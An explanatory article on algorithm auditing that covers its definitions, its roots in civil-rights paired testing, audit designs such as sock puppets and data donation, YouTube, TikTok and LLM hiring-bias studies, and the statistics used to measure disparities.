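# Algorithm audits, independent AI evaluation and what they teach crowdsourced red-teaming

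## What an algorithm audit is and where the method came from

An algorithm audit is an independent test of a system that makes or shapes decisions, such as a program that ranks job applicants, sets prices, orders search results or answers legal questions. The auditor compares what the system does with a stated expectation, for example that equally qualified men and women rank equally high. The purpose is to hold someone accountable for the result. University researchers, journalists, campaign groups, regulators and paid consultants all carry out audits. Published algorithm audits date back to the early 2010s, but the method began earlier, with civil-rights groups in the United States that wanted to know whether landlords and employers were turning Black applicants away.

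### What counts as an audit

There is no single accepted definition of an algorithm audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, set four conditions. The assessor must be independent of the team that built the system, though both may work for the same company. The target must be a specific, real system, not a toy model that the researchers trained themselves. Somebody must have specified what the system ought to do, whether as a loose principle or as a numerical threshold. Finally, the purpose must be accountability, which means the result has to feed into a judgment that has consequences.

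Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, defined an audit differently, as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". The system has to be in commercial or public use, but the investigator doesn't have to be independent. Bandy therefore counted a study of LinkedIn's talent search by researchers who worked from the code and tested a fairer ranking on live users. The broadest definition comes from *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by a group of writers called the Marquand House Collective. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes it as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to an AI system. This definition doesn't specify who does the evaluation or why.

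The definitions differ on whether a product team's check of its own product counts as an audit. It would count under the Collective's sentence, taken alone. Birhane and colleagues would exclude it, and Diakopoulos would rather call it "evaluation" or "assurance". The stricter usage seems better, since people outside the team have to rely on the result.

It also helps to distinguish audits from three related methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets developers compare models and can also give auditors a way to measure a system. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) includes tests against a defined benchmark among its types of AI assessment, and argues that a defined standard makes it easier to trigger a specific remedy. But a benchmark score is not yet an audit when it isn't tied to a particular deployed system and there is no view of what the score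 should be.

An incident report records a single harmful event, while an algorithm audit looks for a pattern across many cases. In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", although she had no arrest record. After this incident, she conducted an audit by collecting the advertisements that Google showed for more than 2,000 real people's names. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. No single search could have revealed this pattern, which is why Metaxa and colleagues also distinguish audits from ordinary software tests, where each case passes or fails by itself.

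Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its flaws. A red-teamer looks for the worst output and can stop after finding one. An auditor wants to know how often the failure happens and to whom, so they have to choose inputs by a rule that does not favor failures. A hundred successful attacks at a public red-teaming event prove that a chatbot can fail in a hundred ways, but not how often it fails ordinary users.

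### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

Auditors fall into three groups according to their tie to the developer. A first-party auditor works for the developer, a second-party auditor is a contractor the developer hires, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, gives examples of each. Amazon's own staff reviewed an experimental hiring algorithm and found that it discriminated against women, and the company dropped it. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had no contract with the maker of the criminal risk scores it analyzed in 2016.

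Auditors hired by the company they examine are hard to classify. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and published their methods and results in full. Other researchers still protested in an open letter, because pymetrics had marketed the work as a "third-party audit" after paying for it and supplying several of the co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, hired the consultancy ORCAA, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", whether an employee or a hired firm.

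In a Marketplace interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock described a trade-off between access and public disclosure. Internal auditors do not tell the public what they find, and contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Outside auditors publish their findings but have the least access.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, shows most clearly what auditors can do with inside access. It describes an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, auditors review the system's intended use and ask whom it could hurt. During mapping, they record who is building what, interview the engineers and rank the likely failures. They then collect the documentation on data and models before testing anything.

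The paper describes two projects at an imaginary consultancy. The first is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child dead. The second is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its potential harm is less obvious, but the auditors ask about autistic customers and people from cultures with different smiling habits, whom the booth would exclude by design.

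An outside auditor could also find the photo booth's failure, but only after customers had encountered it. Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors usually see only a system's outputs, and usually arrive after launch. Insiders can inspect training data and unfinished models, trace a fault to the decision that caused it, and argue for abandoning the product. Outsiders don't work for the company that owns the product, so they can choose what to investigate and publish unwelcome findings. Raji and colleagues present internal and external audits as complements, since an internal audit leaves documents that an outside auditor could use later, though only if the company releases them.

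### From housing testers to résumés

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the history of audits from the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organizations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. No civil-rights statute yet protected the people affected, so the groups had to rely on evidence to persuade. Residents often collected it themselves, and a 1951 manual explained how a community could survey its own civil rights. By the 1970s, audits had become a tool of enforcement. The federal housing department sponsored large in-person audits across the country, and the results influenced federal policy.

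The basic design was the paired test, in which two testers, or two couples, told the same story and differed only in race. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs visited 25 apartment houses that had advertised vacancies. Landlords told 80% of the white couples that apartments were available, but told fewer than half of the minority couples the same. The landlords had not consented, and the testers lied to them. Social scientists have generally accepted this, because the harm is small and often no other method can document the discrimination.

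Even when researchers match two live testers on height, age, dress and dialect and train them for days, the two will still differ. The testers also know what the study is for, which may affect how they act in front of an employer. Paper applicants avoid both problems, and the best-known study that used them dates from 2004.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They took distinctively white or Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested and dropped the ambiguous ones. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose one of each to carry a Black-sounding name.

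Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The ratio is 1.50, hence the famous "50% more callbacks". Résumés with Black-sounding names therefore received about a third fewer callbacks, not half as many, a point Vecchione and colleagues get wrong. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. Stronger credentials raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

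Random assignment makes it possible to attribute the gap to the name. In ordinary employment data, two applicants who look alike to a researcher may look different to the employer, who knows more about them, so any gap could come from something the researcher never saw. Write Y(W) for whether a given résumé would get a callback under a white-sounding name, and Y(B) for the same résumé under a Black-sounding one. Nobody can observe both at once. But because names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés were alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The difference between the two callback rates therefore estimates the average of Y(W) − Y(B), which is the effect of the name. Chance could still have produced the gap, but with 2,435 résumés in each group, a gap this wide would appear less than once in ten thousand repetitions if names made no difference.

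The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. The experiment varied applicants' names rather than race itself, and some employers may not have noticed the names. It measured callbacks, not whether applicants got jobs, and it could not cover the many jobs that people find through friends.

### Inspectors and hackers

Algorithm auditing also draws on two other sources. One is inspection in finance and in safety-critical industries. Raji and colleagues borrowed the failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search through a design for everything that could go wrong, from aerospace, and the design history file, a running record of each development decision, from medical devices. Finance offers a cautionary example. When companies computerized their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer" until a fraud scandal and a new law in the 1970s made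 them examine the systems directly. Companies also have to hand over their records to financial auditors, a privilege that most algorithm auditors lack.

The method's other source is computer security, where companies pay outside hackers to find security flaws in released software. These bug bounties got at least part of the software industry used to the idea that an outsider who breaks a product may be helping the company that made it.

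Business rivals carried out one of the earliest known audits of a computer system, so it owed little to any of these traditions. American Airlines built SABRE, a booking system for travel agents, in 1960. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), an interview with Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the MIT Press book, describes how competing airlines noticed their flights going missing from SABRE's listings and compiled data on the pattern. The Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book, recounts his testimony that favorable placement was the competitive reason for building the system. Both sides accepted that the listings were biased but disagreed about whether they should be neutral. The Board eventually banned "display bias".

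### What carries over from the older studies, and what does not

Vecchione and colleagues warn that an audit covers only a small part of a process. They cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination happened after the callback. Certifying a risk score as fair without checking what judges do with it has the same problem. The conditions of use also matter. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that they should have set it at 99%. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing a system as people actually use it, which seems necessary to protect the public.

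Randomly assigning names is harder to adapt to algorithms. Many hiring and lending algorithms take no race or gender as input, so an auditor cannot vary it directly. Most audits instead run real or realistic cases through the system and compare outcomes or error rates between groups. A system may treat groups similarly in one population but not in another, so readers can learn little from an audit that does not describe its test data. Vecchione and colleagues criticize ORCAA's HireVue report for finding no bias without giving details of the dataset.

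Algorithm audits have one advantage over many résumé studies, which is that they normally examine a named system with a named owner. Résumé studies often send each employer only one application, so they can measure discrimination across a market but can't identify which employers discriminate. Critics called this "villainy without villains". Affected communities once helped design the studies, but their role has faded since the 1950s. Volunteers can restore it by donating their data or reporting what they see, though this gives researchers less control over the sample.

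### What the first decade of audits covered

Bandy screened 503 papers from a database search, added 36 from other sources, and ended with 62 audits of public systems. The earliest was from 2012, and 22 were from 2019. Bandy classified each audit by the main kind of problematic behavior it examined.

| Behavior | Meaning | Studies | Most frequent domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Media output that misrepresents reality, for instance by political slant | 29 | Search (18), recommendation (7) |
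| Discrimination | Worse treatment or outcomes for some groups | 21 | Search, pricing and vision (5 each) |
| Misjudgement | Wrong predictions or classifications | 7 | Advertising (4), criminal justice (3) |
| Exploitation | Improper use of personal data or others' content | 5 | Advertising (3), search (2) |

The boundaries are somewhat unclear. Two coders agreed only moderately on a first sample of 12 studies, then revised the coding scheme and agreed perfectly on a second sample.

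Of the 62 studies, 25 examined search engines, four criminal justice, two language processing and one mapping. Advertising already had 12, but Bandy asked for more because advertising funds the largest platforms, and also noted how little researchers had learned about Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn. These counts reflect researchers' attention more than harm, and probably convenience too, because anyone can query a search engine. Urman and colleagues argue that independent audits are rare in hiring, banking and policing because outsiders cannot get the data, and they knew of none for the algorithms that governments use in immigration cases.

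### The steps in order

A recent audit from Metaxa's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, which the Penn Engineering interview describes, shows the usual sequence.

1. Expectation: the auditor states what the system ought to do. Metaxa's group compiled abortion law across the United States, by procedure, week of pregnancy and exception, and expected chatbots to answer in line with it.
2. Probe: the auditor feeds the system inputs and keeps the outputs. The group collected thousands of responses from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to questions that people might really ask.
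3. Measurement: the auditor turns outputs into a number and compares groups. Accuracy averaged about 78% across the 50 states, but reached 99% in Vermont and fell as low as 44% in North Dakota, and it was generally worse where the law was more restrictive.
4. Report: the auditor tells the developer, a regulator or the public. Metaxa's group presented its results at a research conference in 2026.
5. Response: somebody with power over the system changes it, restricts it or decides to do nothing. In the SABRE case that was the Civil Aeronautics Board. The auditor seldom controls this step, and Diakopoulos cautions that an audit only supplies information, which others then have to understand and use.

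## Ways of testing a system from the outside

Metaxa's group could test chatbots by sending questions and recording the answers. Many systems are harder to test because what they show depends on the user, the user's past activity and the time. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) described five designs for auditing such systems in a conference paper also called *Auditing Algorithms*, and researchers still use these designs to classify audits.

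### The five designs

In a code audit, the auditor reads a system's source code and sends nothing to the live system. The Civil Aeronautics Board made something like this possible for SABRE in 1984, when it gave anyone who asked the right to see the criteria used to order flights and the weight of each. Internet companies now treat such details as trade secrets, and publishing them in full would also help spammers. Even Reddit, a discussion site whose code was mostly public at the time, withheld the part that frustrates automated voting.

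Even an auditor who has the whole program might learn little from reading it. Engineers don't write a line that tells the computer to discriminate by race, and an unfair result may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Programmers who read Reddit's public ranking code disagreed about what it did, and some ran it on data to find out, a kind of testing that the other audit designs also use.

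In a noninvasive user audit, researchers don't test the platform themselves but ask users what they saw during their ordinary online activity. This could reveal that poorer users get worse search results, but not why, since they may also search for different things. Users may also misremember what they saw. Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys on other subjects in which up to half of the self-reports were wrong. People may also not want to discuss their health or income.

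Data donation does not rely on users' memory. Users install a browser extension that saves what a platform shows them, or they request their own records from the company and pass them on. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) gathered 9.2 million TikTok recommendations from 347 donors. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a later TikTok audit, classes their study as noninvasive. Donated data shows what real people encountered, but it covers only those who agreed to take part. Its coverage also depends on which records they donate, since a viewing history lists what somebody watched but omits what the platform offered and they ignored.

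A scraping audit uses a program to request pages or search results repeatedly, without trying to pass for a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses this way and counted 76,897 film categories. Scraping works well for finding out what a public site contains, but it is less useful for studying personalized results. It also often depends on technical access that the company can withdraw. Many YouTube audits relied on the site's interface for outside programs, which no longer offers the functions they needed, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

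In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users. The researcher gives each fake account a trait, such as a location or a viewing history, and records what the platform shows it. Because the researcher assigns the traits, they can attribute a difference in the output to the trait, as in the résumé experiment. Fake accounts can also represent people who would be hard to recruit, such as people with HIV. Sandvig and colleagues expected legal trouble to rule out this design in many important cases, since platforms' terms of service forbid automated accounts. Researchers used it anyway, and sock puppet audits became more common.

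Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced or collaborative audit, which replaces the programs with people. Paid workers or volunteers carry out set tasks, such as searching for the same phrase from different countries, and send in the results. Unlike data donors, they follow instructions, so they can pretend to have an interest or trait they lack. Using people carries less legal risk than using bots, but it costs more, and no two testers are identical. Customers of Priceline, a travel site where buyers name their own price, had already done something similar informally. They compared their bids on a forum called BiddingForTravel and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false.

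### Arrest ads beside names

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), a study of arrest ads, was closest to a scraping audit. Sweeney started with 63 first names, nearly all of which earlier research had linked to Black or white babies. The ads appeared only for an exact first and last name, so she collected 2,184 full names of real people from professional web pages and a people-search site. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with Black-sounding names looked Black and 96% of those with white-sounding names looked white.

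In the autumn of 2012, Latanya Sweeney searched for a list of Black-sounding and white-sounding names, each once on Google and once on Reuters, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's stored data between searches so that one would not influence the next. Most of the ads came from companies that sell public records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". On Reuters, the word appeared in 60% of the company's 488 ads for Black-sounding names and 48% of its 638 ads for white-sounding names. The well-known figure of 25% is the relative difference between those shares, which are 12 percentage points apart. On Google, 92% of the company's ads for Black-sounding names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-sounding names, though the second figure is based on only 66 ads.

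The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name. One exception to the pattern was "Dustin", a mostly white name that drew arrest ads 81% of the time on Reuters. Sweeney searched for each name only once per site, so the study is reliable about the two groups but much less so about any single name. It also couldn't determine who was responsible for the difference. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If so, the difference arose after the ads reached Google, but nobody could confirm that by searching.

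### Job ads for simulated men and women

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) came closer to a true experiment with a tool called AdFisher. It opens browsers with no history, and each acts as a separate simulated user. In the best-known experiment, AdFisher used Google's settings page to randomly set the gender of 1,000 simulated users, half to male and half to female. They all visited the same 100 job sites and then collected the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website.

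Ads change constantly, and the team could run only ten browsers at once. If the simulated men had run on Monday and the simulated women on Tuesday, any difference in the ads they saw might have come from the day rather than from gender. AdFisher therefore ran the browsers in 100 blocks of ten, each with five men and five women running at the same time on the same computer, and compared users only within their block.

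AdFisher tested whether the two groups had seen different ads by training a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the ads shown to 900 simulated users. The classifier then predicted the gender of the other 100 from their ads alone. It was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Datta and colleagues used a permutation test to work out how easily luck could produce such a score. If gender had no effect on the ads, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them within each block should not lower the score much. There are 252 ways to label five users in a block of ten as male, so the ten blocks in the test set allow 252¹⁰ labelings, or about 10²⁴. AdFisher tried a million at random and scored the classifier against each:

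p = (shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) ÷ (all shuffles tried)

The result was below 0.00005, even after a correction for having run five gender experiments.

The strongest clues were two ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. This finding is famous, but when the team repeated the experiment two months later, the service's ads appeared only 48 times, all to simulated men, which was too few to be statistically significant. In the four other gender experiments, the classifier scored between 48% and 57%, and none of the results was significant.

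A less famous finding from the same project held up better. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw ads for a rehabilitation center in all four versions of that experiment. They saw 3,309 of these ads in the first version, while the control group saw none. Google's settings page, which was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them, gave no sign of this.

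Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused either result. Later researchers avoided this problem on Facebook by buying the ads themselves.

### Separating an effect from noise

Random assignment and simultaneous blocks keep an auditor from mistaking differences in timing, or chance differences between accounts, for an effect. The auditor also needs to know how much a system's output varies when the inputs are identical. Two YouTube accounts that have watched the same videos in the same order still get different recommendations, as Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. If two such accounts differ on 30 of 100 recommended videos, then a difference of 32 between a left-wing and a right-wing account is almost no evidence that the accounts' politics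 affected the recommendations.

The remedy is to run several identical accounts at once. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 new TikTok accounts every week, three for each combination of political leaning and state. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes a stricter method, in which researchers copy one trained account so that all the copies start out the same before they change a setting.

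Auditors also need to control where their accounts appear to be. Ibrahim and colleagues used rerouted internet connections and false GPS signals to make their accounts appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran everything on machines inside the country. It also used each sock puppet only once, so that earlier viewing could not affect a later test.

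A finding of no difference between accounts means little if the platform never detected the traits they were supposed to have. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left- or right-leaning videos, then checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether TikTok had detected the leaning. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) likewise set out requirements for verifying a demographic profile.

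Auditors can also compare a system's output before and after a change in user activity. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading news elsewhere on the web changes what YouTube recommends. They recorded each account's recommendations before it visited any articles, included a control group that visited none, and repeated the test in a browser that blocked tracking. In the ordinary browser, recommended videos became more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. There was no such increase in the browser that blocked tracking. This is a preliminary result from 100 accounts, and the effect is tiny.

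No audit design can prevent a system's owner from changing it during the study. Ibrahim and colleagues collected more than 280,000 TikTok recommendations over 27 weeks. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their views than Democratic accounts did, and the share of such content grew in both groups as the election approached. The researchers couldn't tell whether TikTok had changed its software or users had changed what they posted and watched. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) conclude that auditors should monitor deployed systems continuously and report the risk of a violation rather than a single verdict. This is sensible, but few outside auditors could afford to do it.

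### Realism against control on YouTube

YouTube has attracted many sock puppet audits, often about whether its recommendations lead viewers toward extreme politics. The largest of those discussed here is Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece from one of five political categories. Each puppet then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations from a random starting video for up to 20 steps. To place a video politically, the team looked up the Twitter users who had mentioned it and counted how many prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts they followed:

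slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

A score of −1 is furthest left and +1 is furthest right.

The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing puppets, and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. YouTube was recommending more of what an account had already watched. The evidence that its recommendations became more extreme was much weaker. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

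The team also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet more than 32% of the puppets encountered at least one. The two figures are compatible, so YouTube could accurately quote the first and a critic the second. If each video had a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 videos would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

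The puppets allowed clean comparisons, but they watched 100 political videos of a single slant, 30 seconds at a time, which few people do. They were also logged out. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) explain in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, an earlier version of the study, that there were too many puppets to create an account for each, and that YouTube can personalize through cookies without one. In their own tests, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations matched the viewing history differently for logged-out browsers than for logged-in ones.

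Some audits use even simpler puppets. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots with no cookies made more than 12,000 visits to YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. These visits show what a newcomer would see, but not what a regular viewer would. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explores a way to run more accounts with less work. More accounts don't by themselves make a sample representative, though, and the paper notes that representative samples are hard for outside auditors to build.

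Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to get realism without losing control. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. They chose 125 histories, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right channels, because such people are rare and unlikely to volunteer for a study. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead, picking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers compared the results by subtraction:

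preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched

Under all three rules, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up on average with fewer partisan videos than the person did, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube were pushing people toward extremes. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos.

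These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Haroon and colleagues. YouTube can recommend right-wing videos to right-wing viewers and still recommend milder ones than they would pick for themselves. The second study also has weaknesses. The real people had been using YouTube, so their "own" choices included recommendations they had accepted. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and ran in 2023, four years after YouTube changed its recommender to reduce harmful content. Neither study can show how the recommender affected viewers before that change.

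### Changing only the name in a prompt

The résumé experiment is easier to run on a language model than on an employer, who would notice receiving the same résumé twice under different names. If the model has no memory of earlier sessions, an auditor can submit the same résumé under each name and observe both outcomes. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor submits each version repeatedly and compares the average scores.

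*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs and randomizing the race and gender each résumé suggested. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. With a fixed cutoff for hiring, the gaps would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. That is a small effect for one applicant, but it could affect many people if employers used the same model.

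Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a candidate with a male first name and one with a female first name. Rozado submitted each pair of résumés twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 30,800 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, so an auditor who always listed the man first could have reported a bias in favor of men. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the gender difference was negligible.

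The format of the task therefore matters as much as the applicant's name. An employer who ranks applicants by individual scores would get a different result from one who asks a model to pick the best applicant, and commercial hiring software adds its own instructions and filters. Developers have released newer models since these tests. The results are good evidence about those models under those prompts, but an auditor would need to repeat the test on the product an employer uses.

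### One stated property or an open question

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, divide audits by the kind of question they ask. A "Bobby" audit, named after the British constable, checks one precisely stated property. Suppose that a flight-search site claims to list flights from cheapest to most expensive. For any two flights in positions i and j, the claim is:

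if i < j, then cost(i) ≤ cost(j)

A single pair of flights in the wrong order disproves the claim that a service sorts flights correctly. Finding no such pair proves much less, because an auditor can rarely try every possible search. Some expectations are also hard to test mechanically. A mechanical test can check whether a service shows ads to anyone who gives an age below nine, but not whether it shows them "shocking" videos.

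A "Sherlock" audit begins without a precise claim to test. If the company says only that it sorts flights by "relevance", the auditor might collect thousands of rankings and look for what explains them, such as price, duration or airline. The auditor often builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the system, and studies that instead. This approach can uncover problems that nobody thought to specify, but it takes more queries and human judgment, and the company can object that the surrogate is wrong. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore expect Bobby audits to be more useful in court and Sherlock audits to serve mainly to alert the public.

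An auditor can first search for a pattern and then test it on new data. AdFisher searched the ads shown to 900 simulated users for any difference between men and women, then tested the pattern it found on 100 users whose ads it had not yet examined. The second group was needed because a search through hundreds of different ads would almost certainly turn up some difference by chance.

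## Measuring a disparity and judging how certain it is

AdFisher's classifier could tell simulated men from simulated women by their ads alone. This showed that the two groups got different ads, but it didn't measure the size of the difference in a way that a regulator could compare with a limit. An auditor usually needs to know how unequal the outcomes are and how much of the inequality could be due to chance. Inequality can be measured in several ways, and a system that passes on one measure can fail on another.

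### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures need only a count of who applied and who got through:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

demographic parity gap = the difference between two groups' selection rates

Suppose a hiring program screens 200 men and 200 women, and selects 60 men and 42 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21. The women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, and the gap is 0.09, or nine percentage points. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires a gap of zero.

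The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group, so the program in the example would fail. Failing doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still try to show that the procedure is necessary for the job. New York City also uses the impact ratio in the audits it requires of hiring software.

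The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The same program rejected 70% of the men and 79% of the women, a ratio of 0.89, which looks much better. A ratio can also make a small gap look large. For example, selection rates of 2% and 1% give an impact ratio of 0.50. Publishing the underlying rates as well is safer.

None of these measures accounts for qualifications, and the men in the example may have had more relevant experience. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test for rankings that first removes whatever job-relevant features can explain, then checks whether the remainder still depends on the group. But someone has to decide which features are legitimate, and a difference in education or experience may itself come from earlier discrimination.

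### How much could be luck

The 400 applicants are a sample of all the people the program might screen, and another 400 would give somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. For selection rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation is:

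gap ± 1.96 × √[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

In the example the square root comes to 0.043, so the interval is 0.09 ± 0.085, or about 0.005 to 0.175. The data barely rule out a gap of zero, and the true gap could be as small as half a percentage point or as large as 17 points. With 100 people per group and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but the interval widens to between −0.03 and 0.21, which includes zero.

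With 200 people per group, the interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so even the larger sample is too small to show that the true ratio is below 0.80.

This makes a fixed threshold a poor test for small employers. If an employer selects from two groups of 20 applicants at the same underlying rate of 30%, one group's impact ratio will fall below 0.80 about 62% of the time by luck alone. A large employer, meanwhile, can pass despite a gap that luck could not plausibly explain. With 20,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, although 1,000 more people would have been selected at the higher rate.

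Ferrara makes the same criticism of fixed thresholds and recommends a statistical test suited to the size of each group. The method also gives the smallest disparity that a sample of a given size could reveal. In the hiring example with 100 people per group, an observed gap of less than about 12 points would not have been statistically significant. If auditors report "no significant disparity" without this figure, readers learn very little, because a small enough sample will produce that result for almost any system.

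### When a test finds no failures

Sometimes an auditor looks for a failure and never sees one. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 test questions without giving a harmful answer. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each answer fails independently with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit for f is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

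(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 clean answers, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%. To bring that limit down to one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 clean answers, which may be more queries than the developer allows.

The rule assumes that trials are independent. A hundred rewordings of one question may well succeed or fail together, in which case they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials. The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones that matter, so counts of successful attacks in red-teaming must be interpreted differently.

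### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates are enough when the auditor only wants to know who got the job. A system that makes predictions can also be wrong, and the auditor can compare its mistakes once the outcomes are known. Take a tool that flags people as likely to commit another crime:

false positive rate (FPR) = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who does not reoffend

false negative rate (FNR) = people wrongly left unflagged ÷ everyone who reoffends

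positive predictive value (PPV) = people rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value have different denominators, so they are useful to different people. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the share of such people the tool flags anyway. A judge looking at a flag wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right.

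Many tools give a score, and calibration applies to the score itself. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes calibration as a match between predicted risk and actual risk in the population. If a tool assigns a 30% risk to some men and some women, about 30% of those men and 30% of those women should have the outcome.

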